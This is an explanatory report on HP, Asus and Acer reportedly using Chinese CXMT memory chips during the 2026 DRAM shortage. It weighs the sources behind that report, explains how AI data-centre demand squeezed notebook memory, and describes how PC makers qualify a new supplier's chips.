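# HP, Asus and Acer's use of Chinese CXMT memory during the 2026 chip shortage

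## What was reported in August 2026, and what is confirmed

In early August 2026 *Nikkei Asia*, the Japanese Nikkei group's English-language business publication, reported that the PC makers HP, Asus and Acer had begun putting Chinese memory chips into a few of their notebook computers. The chips are DRAM, a computer's working memory, and are made by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of Hefei. Nikkei's sources said that the quantities were very small and that the notebooks were not for sale in the United States.

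The move was a response to a memory shortage, which arose because AI data centres had been buying memory faster than the industry could make it. In *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (December 2025), the market research firm IDC called the shortage unprecedented and said its effects could last well into 2027. By August 2026, DRAM cost three times what it had eighteen months before, according to Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China's CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026).

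The purchases were small but unusual for the industry. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States have long supplied about 90% of the world's DRAM, and international PC brands routinely bought from them. CXMT sold mostly inside China.

### DRAM, DDR5, LPDDR5X and HBM

When someone opens a program, a notebook copies it from the storage drive into DRAM, where the processor can reach it far more quickly. A DRAM chip holds each bit as an electric charge in a microscopic capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. No notebook works without DRAM. A manufacturer short of DRAM can put less in each machine, build fewer machines, or find another supplier.

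Notebooks use two main kinds of memory, and CXMT makes both. DDR5 is the current standard for PCs and servers, and in a notebook it usually sits on a small module that the owner can replace. LPDDR5X is a low-power type for thin notebooks and phones, and manufacturers normally solder it to the circuit board. KitGuru reported in *PC manufacturers are reportedly turning to Chinese memory as global shortage bites* that CXMT showed DDR5-8000 and LPDDR5X-10667 products in late 2025. The numbers give the speed in millions of data transfers per second. Because both types are industry standards, a CXMT chip can in principle replace a Samsung chip of the same type, but a PC maker first tests a new supplier's part for months, a process known as qualification.

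High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor. Notebooks do not use it, but it affects their memory supply because HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same silicon wafers in the same companies' factories.

CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker and the world's fourth largest, with 7.6% of global DRAM revenue in the first quarter of 2026 compared with 89.7% for the three large memory makers combined, according to the research firm TrendForce in *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026). CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai in late July 2026, days before the Nikkei story, and they rose 466%.

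### What Nikkei's sources described

Unnamed sources told Nikkei that many major PC makers had finished qualifying CXMT's DRAM around the middle of the year, and that HP, Asus and Acer had since started using it in notebooks. Tom's Hardware, in *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory*, quoted a description of the number of chips as "very limited" and said the number of models was equally small. "Many" presumably means more than three, but the coverage does not identify the other PC makers.

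The sources said volumes were small because CXMT was keeping much of its output for Chinese customers such as Huawei, and buyers found it hard to secure deliveries beyond the current quarter. They said the PC makers were also wary of offending the three large memory makers and had to consider the Pentagon's listing of CXMT as a company with ties to China's military.

One source told Nikkei that CXMT's DRAM was "definitely no cheaper than the likes of Samsung." If that is right, the three brands were seeking supply, since buying from CXMT would have saved them little. But the remark refers to quotes at one moment in a fast-moving market, and the coverage includes no actual prices to check it against.

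It is hard to judge from outside how much the unnamed sources could know, but TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus* describes two of them as an executive at one PC company and a supply chain manager who works with HP and Asus. The manager said the brands did not want to neglect a potentially important supplier while the market was so tight. A person in that job could plausibly know what HP and Asus were buying. The executive could work for any PC company, so neither description ties a source to Acer in particular.

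The story spread within a day or two, but Tom's Hardware, TechRadar, Semafor and TrendForce were all summarising Nikkei. Together, their summaries count as only one piece of evidence on whether CXMT chips are inside these notebooks.

Some details also appear in only one account of the Nikkei article. *HP, Asus and Acer reportedly turn to CXMT for laptop memory* (Wang, 2026), published in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, says the chips were going into selected budget notebooks. Tom's Hardware and TrendForce mentioned a small number of models but not their price. The budget label is plausible because, according to TechRadar, PC makers had been steering scarce memory towards their premium models, which would leave cheaper machines short first. But it is safer to treat the label as DIGITIMES's description than as something Nikkei established. TechRadar's figure of "a few thousand budget laptops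 in Europe and Asia" is even less well supported, since it appears in a passage of commentary with no source for the number or the regions.

The August accounts leave the following undisclosed:

- the names of the notebook models
- the countries where the brands sell them, beyond the exclusion of the United States
- whether the chips are DDR5 or LPDDR5X
- how many chips the brands bought, and how many notebooks contain them
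- what each brand paid
- whether the brand bought the chips itself or left the purchase to a contract manufacturer, meaning a company that designs or assembles notebooks for another company's label

The last item is an open question for Acer and Asus. In February, Nikkei first reported that PC makers were considering Chinese memory. Its sources said that HP and Dell had begun qualifying CXMT's DRAM themselves, while Acer and Asus were asking their Chinese partners to find Chinese-made chips, as Tom's Hardware reported at the time. If that arrangement continued into the summer, Acer's dealings with CXMT may be rather different from HP's.

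### The companies' answers

Acer gave Nikkei the only substantive reply. It said that it does not disclose its suppliers. It also said that it stays in close contact with manufacturers and suppliers worldwide to respond to changes in component prices, and that it works with several of them to make its supply chain more resilient. Tom's Hardware noted that Acer did not deny the report.

That is true, but it is weak evidence. A company that never names its suppliers would give this answer whether or not it was buying from CXMT.

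Reports conflict on how the other companies responded. TechRadar wrote that HP declined to comment and Asus did not respond. PC Gamer, in *Chinese RAM is reportedly landing in laptops from HP, Asus and Acer*, wrote that Asus declined and that HP and CXMT did not respond. Tom's Hardware wrote that only Acer responded. One of these writers presumably mixed up the names, but it matters little because neither HP nor Asus confirmed or denied the purchases in any of the three accounts.

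The companies' silence is weak evidence that the report is true. If the story were false, they could easily have denied it, and a denial would have helped HP in particular because American politicians were already attacking the idea of buying from CXMT. But large companies routinely decline to discuss their suppliers, whether or not a report is true.

### Evidence from outside the Nikkei report

On August 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Apple had been testing CXMT's memory in iPhones and MacBooks, and that HP and Acer had started using CXMT chips in devices sold outside the United States. Reuters relayed the report in *Apple Tests China's CXMT Memory Chips For iPhones and MacBooks* (2026) but said it could not immediately verify it.

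This is a second confirmation only if the Journal had its own sources. It may have, or it may have been repeating what Nikkei had published a few days earlier. Reuters' summary attributes the claims about Apple to "people familiar with the matter" but gives no basis for the sentence on HP and Acer. The absence of Asus weakly suggests separate reporting, since a copy of Nikkei's list would have included all three companies, but a writer adding background to a story about Apple could easily have dropped one.

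TrendForce summarized the news and added its own assessment, which is less specific but does not depend on Nikkei in the same way. The firm said CXMT had secured design wins with a limited number of international customers, while its shipments remained heavily concentrated in China. A design win is a customer's decision to build a supplier's part into a product. TrendForce did not name the customers, so its assessment cannot confirm that HP, Asus or Acer is among them, but it makes sales of the kind Nikkei described more believable. In an article published just before the Nikkei report, Barbora Valockova, a research fellow at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, told Fortune (2026) that adoption of Chinese chips was likely to be selective.

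Reuters noted in *HP, Dell, Acer and Asus mull using Chinese memory chips* (2026) that it could not verify Nikkei's February story either. In mid-June, Tom's Hardware reported in the headline of *Chinese memory brands ditch Samsung and Micron* that HP, Dell and the memory brand Corsair were already adopting Chinese-made DDR5 chips. The story drew on the Chinese technology site ITHome. Use normally follows qualification, and Nikkei's sources put the end of qualification around the middle of the year. Mid-June is close enough for the two accounts to be compatible, particularly if "adopting" covered testing as well as shipping. Dell appears in both earlier stories but not in the August list, and the coverage does not explain why.

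The evidence is firmer for desktop motherboards. Gigabyte, which makes them, has announced support for CXMT's memory, and PC Gamer reported that many component makers began validating their products for Chinese memory in July. This makes it more likely that the chips work in ordinary PCs, but it doesn't show which notebooks contain them.

HP's next results covered the three months to July 31, which include the period when Nikkei's sources say PC makers completed qualification. Futurum's *HP Q3 FY 2026* quotes Bruce Broussard, the interim chief executive, as saying that the company's "ongoing strategy to address environmental constraints" had brought "meaningful improvements in memory supply." That could mean a new supplier, larger stocks, or better terms from existing suppliers. HP's PC division took in $11.77 billion in the quarter, so a small purchase of memory for a few models would not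 be noticeable in its revenue. HP still had a motive to look for more sources, because it predicted on its call with analysts that memory prices would keep rising, though more slowly, as CRN reported in *HP Expects 'Slower Rate' Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On*.

In September, Acer's chairman and chief executive, Jason Chen, publicly called the new Chinese memory supply disruptive to pricing, as Lee (2026) reported in *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*. Morales (2026), in *Acer CEO says memory makers are hyping 2030 shortage fears*, linked Chen's forecast that PC prices would fall in late 2027 to cheaper Chinese capacity coming into production. This seems slightly at odds with the August claim that CXMT was no cheaper than Samsung, although a forecast for 2027 and a price quote from the summer of 2026 can both be right. Chen was talking about the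 market as a whole. His remarks show that Acer's management was paying attention to Chinese supply, but in these remarks he did not say that Acer was buying it.

Chen also said that component shortages were easing and that memory was tight only at the high end of DDR5. DIGITIMES also described supplies of mainstream PC memory as improving by late September, in summaries on its page *News tagged Acer*. The conditions that pushed the three brands towards CXMT had therefore begun to change within two months of the Nikkei report. That report described the situation in early August, so it does not establish whether the same models still contained CXMT chips in December or whether the quantities had grown.

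The report is probably right in outline, but the evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. It is strongest for HP, where it comes from Nikkei's sources, the Journal's sentence, and accounts going back to February that HP was testing the chips. The evidence for Acer comes from Nikkei and the Journal. Only Nikkei directly reports that Asus used the chips, although one of its sources works with Asus. The small scale is the most certain detail, since CXMT's commitments to Chinese customers would have kept volumes down even if the PC makers had wanted more.

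Anyone with the right notebook can also easily test the basic claim. DRAM chips carry their manufacturer's markings, and a DDR5 module stores an identification code that free software can display. One retail HP, Asus or Acer machine with factory-installed CXMT chips would confirm the claim for that brand. Finding Samsung chips in a machine would prove very little, because PC makers often use memory from several suppliers in the same model.

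## How AI data centres left notebook makers short of memory

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make memory for notebooks, phones and servers in the same factories, and can change how much of each they make. When AI data centre operators began to pay more per wafer than notebook makers did, the three companies shifted wafers to data centre memory. The supply of notebook memory fell short of demand, even though the industry was on course to make more DRAM than the year before.

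### HBM and server DRAM

An AI server needs HBM to feed data to its AI processors. It also needs ordinary server DRAM, mostly DDR5, for the central processors that run the rest of the machine.

HBM3e, a recent generation of HBM, sold for more than four times the price of DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), republished by the trade site I-Connect007. S&P Global (2026), summarising remarks by a Micron executive, reported that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit of conventional DRAM, and that the ratio is rising. Wccftech's *RAM Shortage 2026 Explained* (2026) attributes this partly to complex packaging, which leaves fewer working chips per wafer. If the price comparison is per bit, a wafer of HBM brought in roughly a third more revenue than a wafer of DDR5 (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33), though stacking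 the chips adds cost.

Late in 2025 the demand spread to ordinary server memory. Cloud companies were increasingly running AI models for users as well as training them, so they built general-purpose servers alongside AI servers. They placed large extra orders for server modules of many sizes, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, added to the demand because they give central processors more scheduling and data preparation to do. Each central processor needs its own DRAM, and DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service, reported that AI servers were moving from one central processor for every eight AI processors to at least one for every four.

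In October 2025 TrendForce forecast that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3e during 2026, which complicates the usual explanation that HBM alone squeezed out notebook memory. The forecast is plausible because, by the arithmetic above, a rise of about a third in DDR5 prices would close the gap with HBM, and contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Memory makers then had a strong reason to produce DDR5, but cloud companies wanted it too, and IDC wrote that suppliers were putting server orders first. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) was already predicting in November 2025 that PC makers' memory stocks would keep falling because server DRAM was crowding them out.

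### A worked example with 100 wafers

Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a month, all for PC memory, and each wafer yields one unit. If the factory moves 10 wafers to HBM, its PC memory output falls from 100 units to 90. HBM needs three times the wafer capacity per bit, so those 10 wafers yield only about 3.3 units of HBM (10 ÷ 3). The table compares this with moving the same 10 wafers to server DDR5.

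| | PC memory | HBM | Server DDR5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 wafers moved to HBM | 90 | 3.3 | 0 | 93.3 |
| 10 wafers moved to server DDR5 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

PC makers lose 10% of their memory either way. The move to HBM also cuts the world's total output of bits by 6.7%, while the move to server DDR5 leaves it unchanged. TrendForce News' *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), relaying Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, gives a higher estimate of the wafer capacity HBM needs per bit, four times that of standard DRAM, which would reduce the total to 92.5 units.

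Real factories use only some of their wafers for PC memory, so the loss to notebooks can be much larger. If 30 of the 100 wafers had been for PCs and all 10 were taken from those 30, PC memory would fall by a third.

The example also leaves out growth. IDC expected DRAM supply to rise by 16% in 2026, less than the historical norm, but demand rose faster.

Estimates of the resulting gap vary widely. DoNews' *DRAM供给持续紧张，NAND将于2027下半年趋宽松* (2026), a machine-written brief on a TrendForce forecast, puts it at 1–2% in 2026 and growing. Notebookcheck's *AI demand could leave PC makers fighting over shrinking DRAM supply*, drawing on DIGITIMES, reported in August that many customers were getting only 60–70% of the volumes they had requested. These figures may be compatible, because buyers who expect a cut tend to request more than they need, which makes the shortfall look larger than it is. Even a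 gap of a few per cent can push prices up steeply, because PC makers cannot ship notebooks without memory and will pay a lot for the last chips available.

### Why new factories take years to help

Memory makers have responded to high prices by investing. In *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*, Deloitte estimates that the three largest may raise their combined capital spending by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027, but expects little effect on supply or prices in the first year or two. A company has to build a plant with cleanrooms, install the production machines, and then adjust the process until enough of the chips on each wafer work.

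Oreskovic (2026), in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip*, estimates that it takes two to three years to build a memory plant and bring it online. Deloitte estimates three to five years, including the time to scale up production. On those figures, a plant approved when prices jumped in late 2025 would open in late 2027 at the earliest and might not reach full output until 2030.

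Projects that were already under way will help somewhat sooner. According to the DoNews brief, most new DRAM capacity will start up in the second half of 2027 and produce useful output in 2028. A Micron vice president told Wccftech that new factories such as the company's plant in Idaho would not make a meaningful difference by 2028. Some of the new capacity will not be used for notebook memory. SK Hynix has reserved its large M15X plant in Cheongju for next-generation memory in response to the HBM shortage, Wccftech reported.

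### What the 70% figure measures

Many accounts of the shortage repeat that data centres will take 70% of the memory made in 2026. In August, Semafor gave this as the share of all memory chip production that AI-driven data centre construction would use. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers will consume 70 percent of memory chips made in 2026* had earlier reported only that data centres in general would consume "up to" 70%. It credited "the latest report" and discussed a *Wall Street Journal* article, but did not say who had calculated the figure. It also left unclear whether "memory" included flash storage as well as DRAM, and whether the share was of bits, wafers or revenue.

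As far as this coverage shows, the 70% figure is an upper estimate for data centres of every kind. Data centres also run websites, email and company databases, and they were large buyers of memory before the AI boom, so the figure does not measure how much memory AI took away from notebooks.

Other estimates define their subject more clearly:

- TrendForce News reported that AI could take nearly 20% of global DRAM supply in 2026. This counts HBM and other high-speed memory by the wafer capacity it uses.
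- IDC estimated in December 2026 that AI customers had secured about half of available memory production capacity through orders and long-term agreements, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).
- Simon Chen, chairman of the memory module maker Adata, said HBM and AI servers could account for nearly 70% of DRAM output in 2027, as Notebookcheck reported. This is a separate forecast for a later year, and it's easy to confuse with the claim about 2026.

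IDC's estimate is probably the most relevant to PC makers, since they cannot buy capacity that AI companies have already reserved.

### How far prices rose

Contract prices matter most to notebook makers. Large buyers such as HP negotiate these prices with memory makers, often for a quarter at a time. Spot prices apply to memory for immediate delivery, and retail prices are what consumers pay for modules in shops.

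TrendForce forecasts the contract price of conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM, every quarter. The table uses its October 2025 forecast for the last quarter of that year, then the figures in Borecraft's *J.P. Morgan Report for Global Memory (DRAM, NAND)*, EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, a July release from TrendForce (2026) and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The last column compounds the increases.

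| Quarter | Rise on the previous quarter | Price level (third quarter of 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 18–23% | 1.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% | 2.2–2.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | 3.5–3.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 4.0–4.6 |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 4.4–5.3 |

Most of these figures are forecasts, so the cumulative level is only approximate. But HP's experience fits the steepest part of the rise. In February 2026 its finance chief, Karen Parkhill, told investors that memory prices were "roughly doubling versus the prior quarter", as Oreskovic reported.

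Other measures for the same months differ. *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (东方财富网, 2026), a brief on the Chinese portal Eastmoney, says TrendForce cited press reports of contract price rises of about 80%, 40% and 20% in the last three quarters of 2026. TechSpot reports that the average DRAM price rose only 47% in the second quarter. That average may include older long-term agreements, some of which keep prices within a fixed range. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese report on TrendForce's research, noted that such agreements were keeping some server memory below market prices.

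Semafor reported that memory prices had tripled in 18 months but did not name the measure it used. Prices in the contract series rose more, roughly quadrupling in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Semafor's figure could be a broad average or a few months old.

The claim that prices rose 400% or more in 12 months, to at least five times their earlier level, looks too high for contract prices. The table implies a rise of about 270–330% in the year to the last quarter of 2026. The claim may come from a J.P. Morgan estimate repeated without its dates. According to Borecraft's summary, the bank put the increase at more than 400% between early 2024 and the end of 2026. Borecraft does not specify whether this refers to contract, spot or retail prices.

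J.P. Morgan's revenue estimates imply a price increase close to the one in the contract table. The bank expected DRAM revenue to grow from $143 billion in 2025 to $634 billion in 2026, a factor of 4.4. If output grew by the 16% that IDC expected, the average price for the year rose by a factor of about 3.8. The comparison is rough because the revenue figures include HBM, which the table excludes.

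Wccftech reported that retail prices for consumer memory rose by as much as 110% in the first quarter of 2026, but that by April some modules were selling for up to 20% below their peak while contract prices were still climbing. Retail prices were rising again by late November, when a 32GB DDR5 kit cost about $675 on average in the United States, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026).

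### What PC makers did besides buying from CXMT

PC makers started by raising prices. In December 2025 IDC reported that Lenovo, Dell, HP, Acer and Asus had warned customers of 15–20% price increases and new contract terms. Wccftech listed reported Dell increases of $130–$230 for business machines with 32GB of memory and $520–$765 for those with 128GB. Oreskovic noted that even Apple, which has more buying power than most of its rivals, raised the price of a MacBook Pro from $1,699 to $1,999 in one week in June 2026.

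Some manufacturers also put less memory in each machine. Wccftech gave the example of a mid-range laptop with 8GB instead of the recommended 16GB, which lets the same chips supply twice as many notebooks. Manufacturers can't market an 8GB laptop under Microsoft's Copilot+ brand for PCs that run AI features on the device, because the label requires at least 16GB.

A PC maker short of chips also earns more by putting them in expensive models, where memory is a smaller part of the price. Notebookcheck wrote that reduced allocations were effectively forcing manufacturers to favour higher-margin products and offer fewer configurations.

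There is less evidence that PC makers delayed launches. Wccftech lists postponement as one of their options, but its example is a series of Nvidia graphics cards. Semafor reported that some manufacturers were reusing outdated components in new machines, and 蘇 reported that some PC brands were again considering GDDR6, an older graphics memory, to cut costs.

PC makers and retailers also built up stock in the first half of 2026 to get ahead of price rises, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). They then had trouble selling it. Worldwide PC shipments fell 3.8% year on year in the second quarter and 20.1% in the third, to 62.7 million.

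These measures either stretched the memory that PC makers could already get or passed its cost on to customers. A new supplier could give PC makers more chips.

### The outlook at the end of 2026

PC forecasts worsened over the year. In November 2025 IDC expected shipments to fall by 2.4% in 2026, and the following month its pessimistic scenario was a fall of 8.9%. Its latest forecast, from December 2026, has shipments dropping 13.9% to 255 million machines in 2026 and another 11.2% to 227 million in 2027. TechSpot reported that the 2027 figure would be the lowest annual total since 2005. IDC expects shipments to recover by only 4% in 2028. Brecher, in *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops*, took the forecast to mean that laptops could cost up to 30% more in 2027.

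Weak PC sales probably account for some of the easing that Acer's Jason Chen described in September, since a market that ships a fifth fewer machines needs fewer chips, even if factories make no more of them. IDC found in October that sellers were worried about excess stock, and thought this could lead to promotions, though at prices well above those of a year earlier.

Supply for PCs may tighten again in 2027. 蘇 reported that memory makers were delivering the volumes they had agreed with PC makers for 2026, but that TrendForce thought PC memory supply could shrink the next year as capacity moved to servers, so PC makers were still buying heavily. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, quoted more pessimistic industry sources, who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. This is hard to believe as a forecast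 of total output, because TrendForce expects DRAM output to rise in 2027. The sources may have meant shipments to lower-priority customers.

DRAM prices are still rising, but more slowly. On November 18 TrendForce forecast rises of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would then end 2027 between 8% and 31% higher than a year earlier. A week later, the firm's main forecast was that contract prices would stay flat in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028.

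The main uncertainty is how much AI companies will buy. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reported that some cloud providers began cutting their orders for server memory in the last quarter of 2026, but that others quickly took up the supply. Buyers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because US policy might slow data centre construction and Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). High prices may themselves reduce demand, since cloud companies could put less memory in each AI system, a possibility TrendForce (2026) raised in August.

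Hunt (2026) reported in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC does not expect the shortage to ease until late 2028. By then the three large memory makers and CXMT should all have added capacity, but IDC expects much of it to go first to AI and server customers, who bring higher margins.

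## How a notebook maker approves a new memory supplier

When its usual suppliers ran short, HP had to qualify CXMT's chips before using them, as PC makers do with a new supplier's DRAM. A memory fault can crash a notebook or silently corrupt its owner's files, and a brand that ships a bad batch may have to repair thousands of machines. An executive at a gaming PC company said the whole process takes two quarters, Taiwan News reported in February 2026. The estimate is not broken down by stage.

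### The stages of qualification

PC makers do not publish their test plans, but press accounts name many of the tests. TechRadar lists signal-integrity, thermal and platform tests. heise's *Memory crisis* mentions stability and durability tests, and Digital Citizen's *PC makers reportedly secure CXMT memory supply through 2027* adds performance, compatibility and power consumption. Engineers generally work in roughly the following order, though some stages overlap.

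1. The supplier sends sample chips or modules with their specifications. Engineers check that it makes the capacities and speeds the notebook needs. CXMT passes this check on paper, since heise found 24-gigabit DDR5 chips and 16-gigabit LPDDR5X chips in its range. A supplier can still fail if it picks out its best chips as samples and cannot match them in volume.

2. Engineers check the samples against the standard published by JEDEC, the industry body for memory. The standard fixes the connections, voltages, commands and timings. A chip might fail by responding too slowly at the lowest permitted voltage. CXMT has argued in court that its products follow the JEDEC standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*.

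3. Signal-integrity tests show whether data crosses the circuit board intact. At DDR5-5600, a common notebook speed, each data line carries 5.6 billion bits a second, so a bit lasts about 0.18 nanoseconds. Reflections and interference from neighbouring lines can blur one bit into the next. If that happens, engineers have to run the memory more slowly or change the board.

4. Thermal tests matter because charge leaks faster from a hot memory cell. Above 85°C, the DDR5 standard requires the system to refresh the chip twice as often. A weak chip loses data in a hot, thin notebook, and an inefficient one shortens battery life. heise thought CXMT's chips might still be less efficient than those of its larger rivals.

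5. Engineers then try the memory with each processor the model will use. At start-up the notebook's firmware, the built-in software that runs before Windows, adjusts the timing of each data line to suit the chips. If it fails to find good settings, the notebook may not start, may not wake from sleep, or may fall back to a lower speed. New firmware can often fix this.

6. Reliability tests run the chips for weeks at high temperature and voltage to imitate years of use. Repeated heating and cooling puts stress on the solder joints. Some chips pass every earlier test and then start to produce errors, or come loose from the board.

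7. In pilot production, the factory builds a small batch of notebooks on its normal assembly line, using chips from several production lots. This can expose variation between lots that a handful of good samples would hide. heise, citing Nikkei, reported in February that CXMT had recently improved both its quality and its yield, the share of chips that work.

8. Finally, the company approves the part for a named notebook model. A different model may have another board layout, processor or cooling system, so engineers have to repeat at least some of the tests before they use the chip there.

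Work on desktop PCs may have made parts of this process easier. By mid-July MSI and Asus had expanded support for CXMT's DDR5 on their motherboards, at speeds of up to DDR5-8200, according to Outlook Respawn's *PC Industry Turns to CXMT as DRAM Supply Crisis Persists* (2026). Asus therefore had firmware that worked with CXMT chips on some desktop boards before Nikkei reported that its notebooks contained them. But notebooks have different wiring and much less cooling, so Asus would still have had to test them separately.

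### Soldered memory and removable modules

A removable module is easier to introduce in small numbers. A small chip on the module stores its speed, timings and manufacturer, which the firmware reads at start-up. The factory can fit the module late in assembly, and a technician can replace it in minutes if it proves faulty. The PC maker can also buy finished modules from a specialist company that has already tested the chips.

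A manufacturer has to choose soldered memory earlier, because the factory attaches LPDDR5X chips when it makes the circuit board, before it knows exactly where every finished notebook will go. Soldered memory usually has no separate module to identify it, so the firmware needs the right settings for each approved chip and a way to tell which one is on the board. If a soldered chip fails, the repairer has to rework or replace the whole board, which usually holds the processor too.

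Modules would be the cheaper choice for a cautious first purchase, so some of the August notebooks may have used DDR5 modules. The evidence for this is weak, because many thin notebooks have no module slot and a PC maker short of LPDDR5X would need soldered chips.

### Who buys the chips

PC brands normally buy the processor, memory and display themselves, and leave minor parts and final assembly to a contract manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *Leading PC manufacturers considering using Chinese memory chips, report claims* described the requests by Acer and Asus in February as a departure from this. The table shows each company's position in February, based on Taiwan News and Reuters accounts of Nikkei's reporting, and whether Nikkei named it as a user of CXMT memory in August.

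| Company | Position in February 2026 | Likely buyer of the chips | Named as a user in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP | Testing CXMT's DRAM, and planning to watch the market until about mid-2026 | HP | Yes |
| Dell | Testing CXMT's DRAM, with no commitment to buy | Dell | No |
| Acer | Open to Chinese chips if its Chinese contract suppliers bought them | Contract manufacturer | Yes |
| Asus | Had asked Chinese production partners to find chips for some notebook projects | Contract manufacturer | Yes |

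When the brand buys the memory, it negotiates the price and quantity with the memory maker, and its own engineers usually lead the tests. The brand then sends the chips to the factory or tells the factory to order them on the agreed terms. HP and Dell appear to have been preparing to buy memory this way.

When the contract manufacturer buys the memory, it finds the chips through its own contacts and includes their cost in the price of the finished notebook. It may also do much of the testing. The brand still has to approve the part, because customers will return a faulty notebook to Acer or Asus no matter who bought the memory.

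This route suited the conditions of early 2026 because CXMT sold mostly inside China, so a Chinese contract manufacturer was more likely than a Taiwanese brand to have a working relationship with it. According to Taiwan News, Acer already relied heavily on Chinese manufacturers for design and production to cut costs. heise thought Lenovo had probably been using CXMT's parts in China for some time. A contract manufacturer that had built machines with CXMT memory for a Chinese brand would already have done some of the testing, which may explain how Acer and Asus were able to use the chips as early as HP.

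The February accounts differ on Acer. heise reported that Acer was in the testing phase with HP and Dell, and that Asus was a little behind. Reuters and Taiwan News said only that Acer was willing to accept chips its suppliers could get. Their more specific wording is probably closer to what Nikkei wrote, though both versions could be true if one of Acer's contractors was already running tests.

### From HP's plan to its reported use

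Reuters reported that in February HP planned to watch the market until about the middle of the year, then probably start buying from CXMT for markets outside the United States if DRAM was still scarce and prices were still rising. Starting the tests before deciding to buy saved HP a wait of around six months if it needed the chips.

Memory contract prices rose by more than half in the second quarter. CRN's *HP's AI PC, Memory Crisis Updates* reports that in May HP's interim chief executive, Bruce Broussard, said he expected memory and storage to remain constrained, with costs rising in each of the company's next two quarters. HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said on the same occasion that the company had "qualified lower-cost components." She probably wasn't referring to CXMT, or not mainly, because DIGITIMES reported in February, according to heise, that CXMT charged about as much as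 its rivals, and a PC contains many other parts that a company can replace with cheaper ones.

Other companies were also becoming more interested in CXMT. In May, SemiAnalysis analyst Ray Wang said geopolitical concerns would make American companies hesitant to use CXMT, but that there was "definitely increasing interest" (*Amid a global memory chip supply crunch, is China the answer?*, The Wire China, 2026).

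Tom's Hardware ran a mid-June headline about Corsair, HP and Dell adopting Chinese-made DDR5, but according to the article itself, only Corsair was already using CXMT chips, in some of its memory kits. HP and Dell had "begun qualifying" the memory, which Nikkei had reported four months earlier. The June article is therefore not evidence that HP or Dell was shipping notebooks with CXMT chips, and it may contain no new information about either company.

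The change probably came in the following weeks. On July 17, Lee (2026) reported in *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory* that PC brands were hurrying to place orders and that CXMT's shipments were reportedly fully booked until the end of 2027. His supply chain sources linked the rush to easing tension between the United States and China and to reports that Apple had tested CXMT's memory. Less than three weeks later, Nikkei's August report put the end of qualification around the middle of the year.

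The timing is consistent with the two-quarter estimate. If HP began testing in January or early February, it would have finished in July or early August, or a little sooner if it started before the new year. The approvals could not have come much before the first notebooks, which is another reason to expect small numbers in August. HP's plan closely matches the later report, which makes the story more believable, but Nikkei is the original source for both.

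### What is known about Dell

Dell was testing CXMT's DRAM in February because it feared prices would keep rising throughout 2026. According to Taiwan News, sources told Nikkei that Dell saw CXMT as a potential "lifesaver" for consumer electronics, but that the tests did not guarantee an immediate purchase. Dell declined to comment.

Two later accounts give conflicting versions of the DIGITIMES report on orders. WhatPSU's *Major PC OEMs Secure DRAM Supply from CXMT Amid Global Shortage* states that Dell, HP and Apple had secured supplies. Digital Citizen lists Dell, HP, Lenovo and Apple as companies "seeking" access to CXMT's output. The published summary of Lee's article does not name Dell and mentions Apple only for its tests and lobbying. "Seeking" is the safer reading because it fits Dell's absence from Nikkei's August list.

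Akhter (2026) wrote in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* on August 13 that Apple, Dell and HP were "currently evaluating" CXMT's memory. Dell may therefore have been the only one of the four companies from February still testing it, but Akhter's information on Dell may have been out of date, because nine days earlier news sites had relayed Nikkei's report that HP was using the chips.

Dell still had a reason to want another supplier in the autumn. Its chief executive was warning that the memory crisis could last until 2030, according to TechRadar's *Chinese chipmaker could hugely ramp up RAM production in 2028*. Dell may well have finished testing, since Nikkei's sources said "many" large PC makers had. But there is no good evidence that it has put CXMT chips in a notebook it sells.

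### How a maker keeps the chips out of one country

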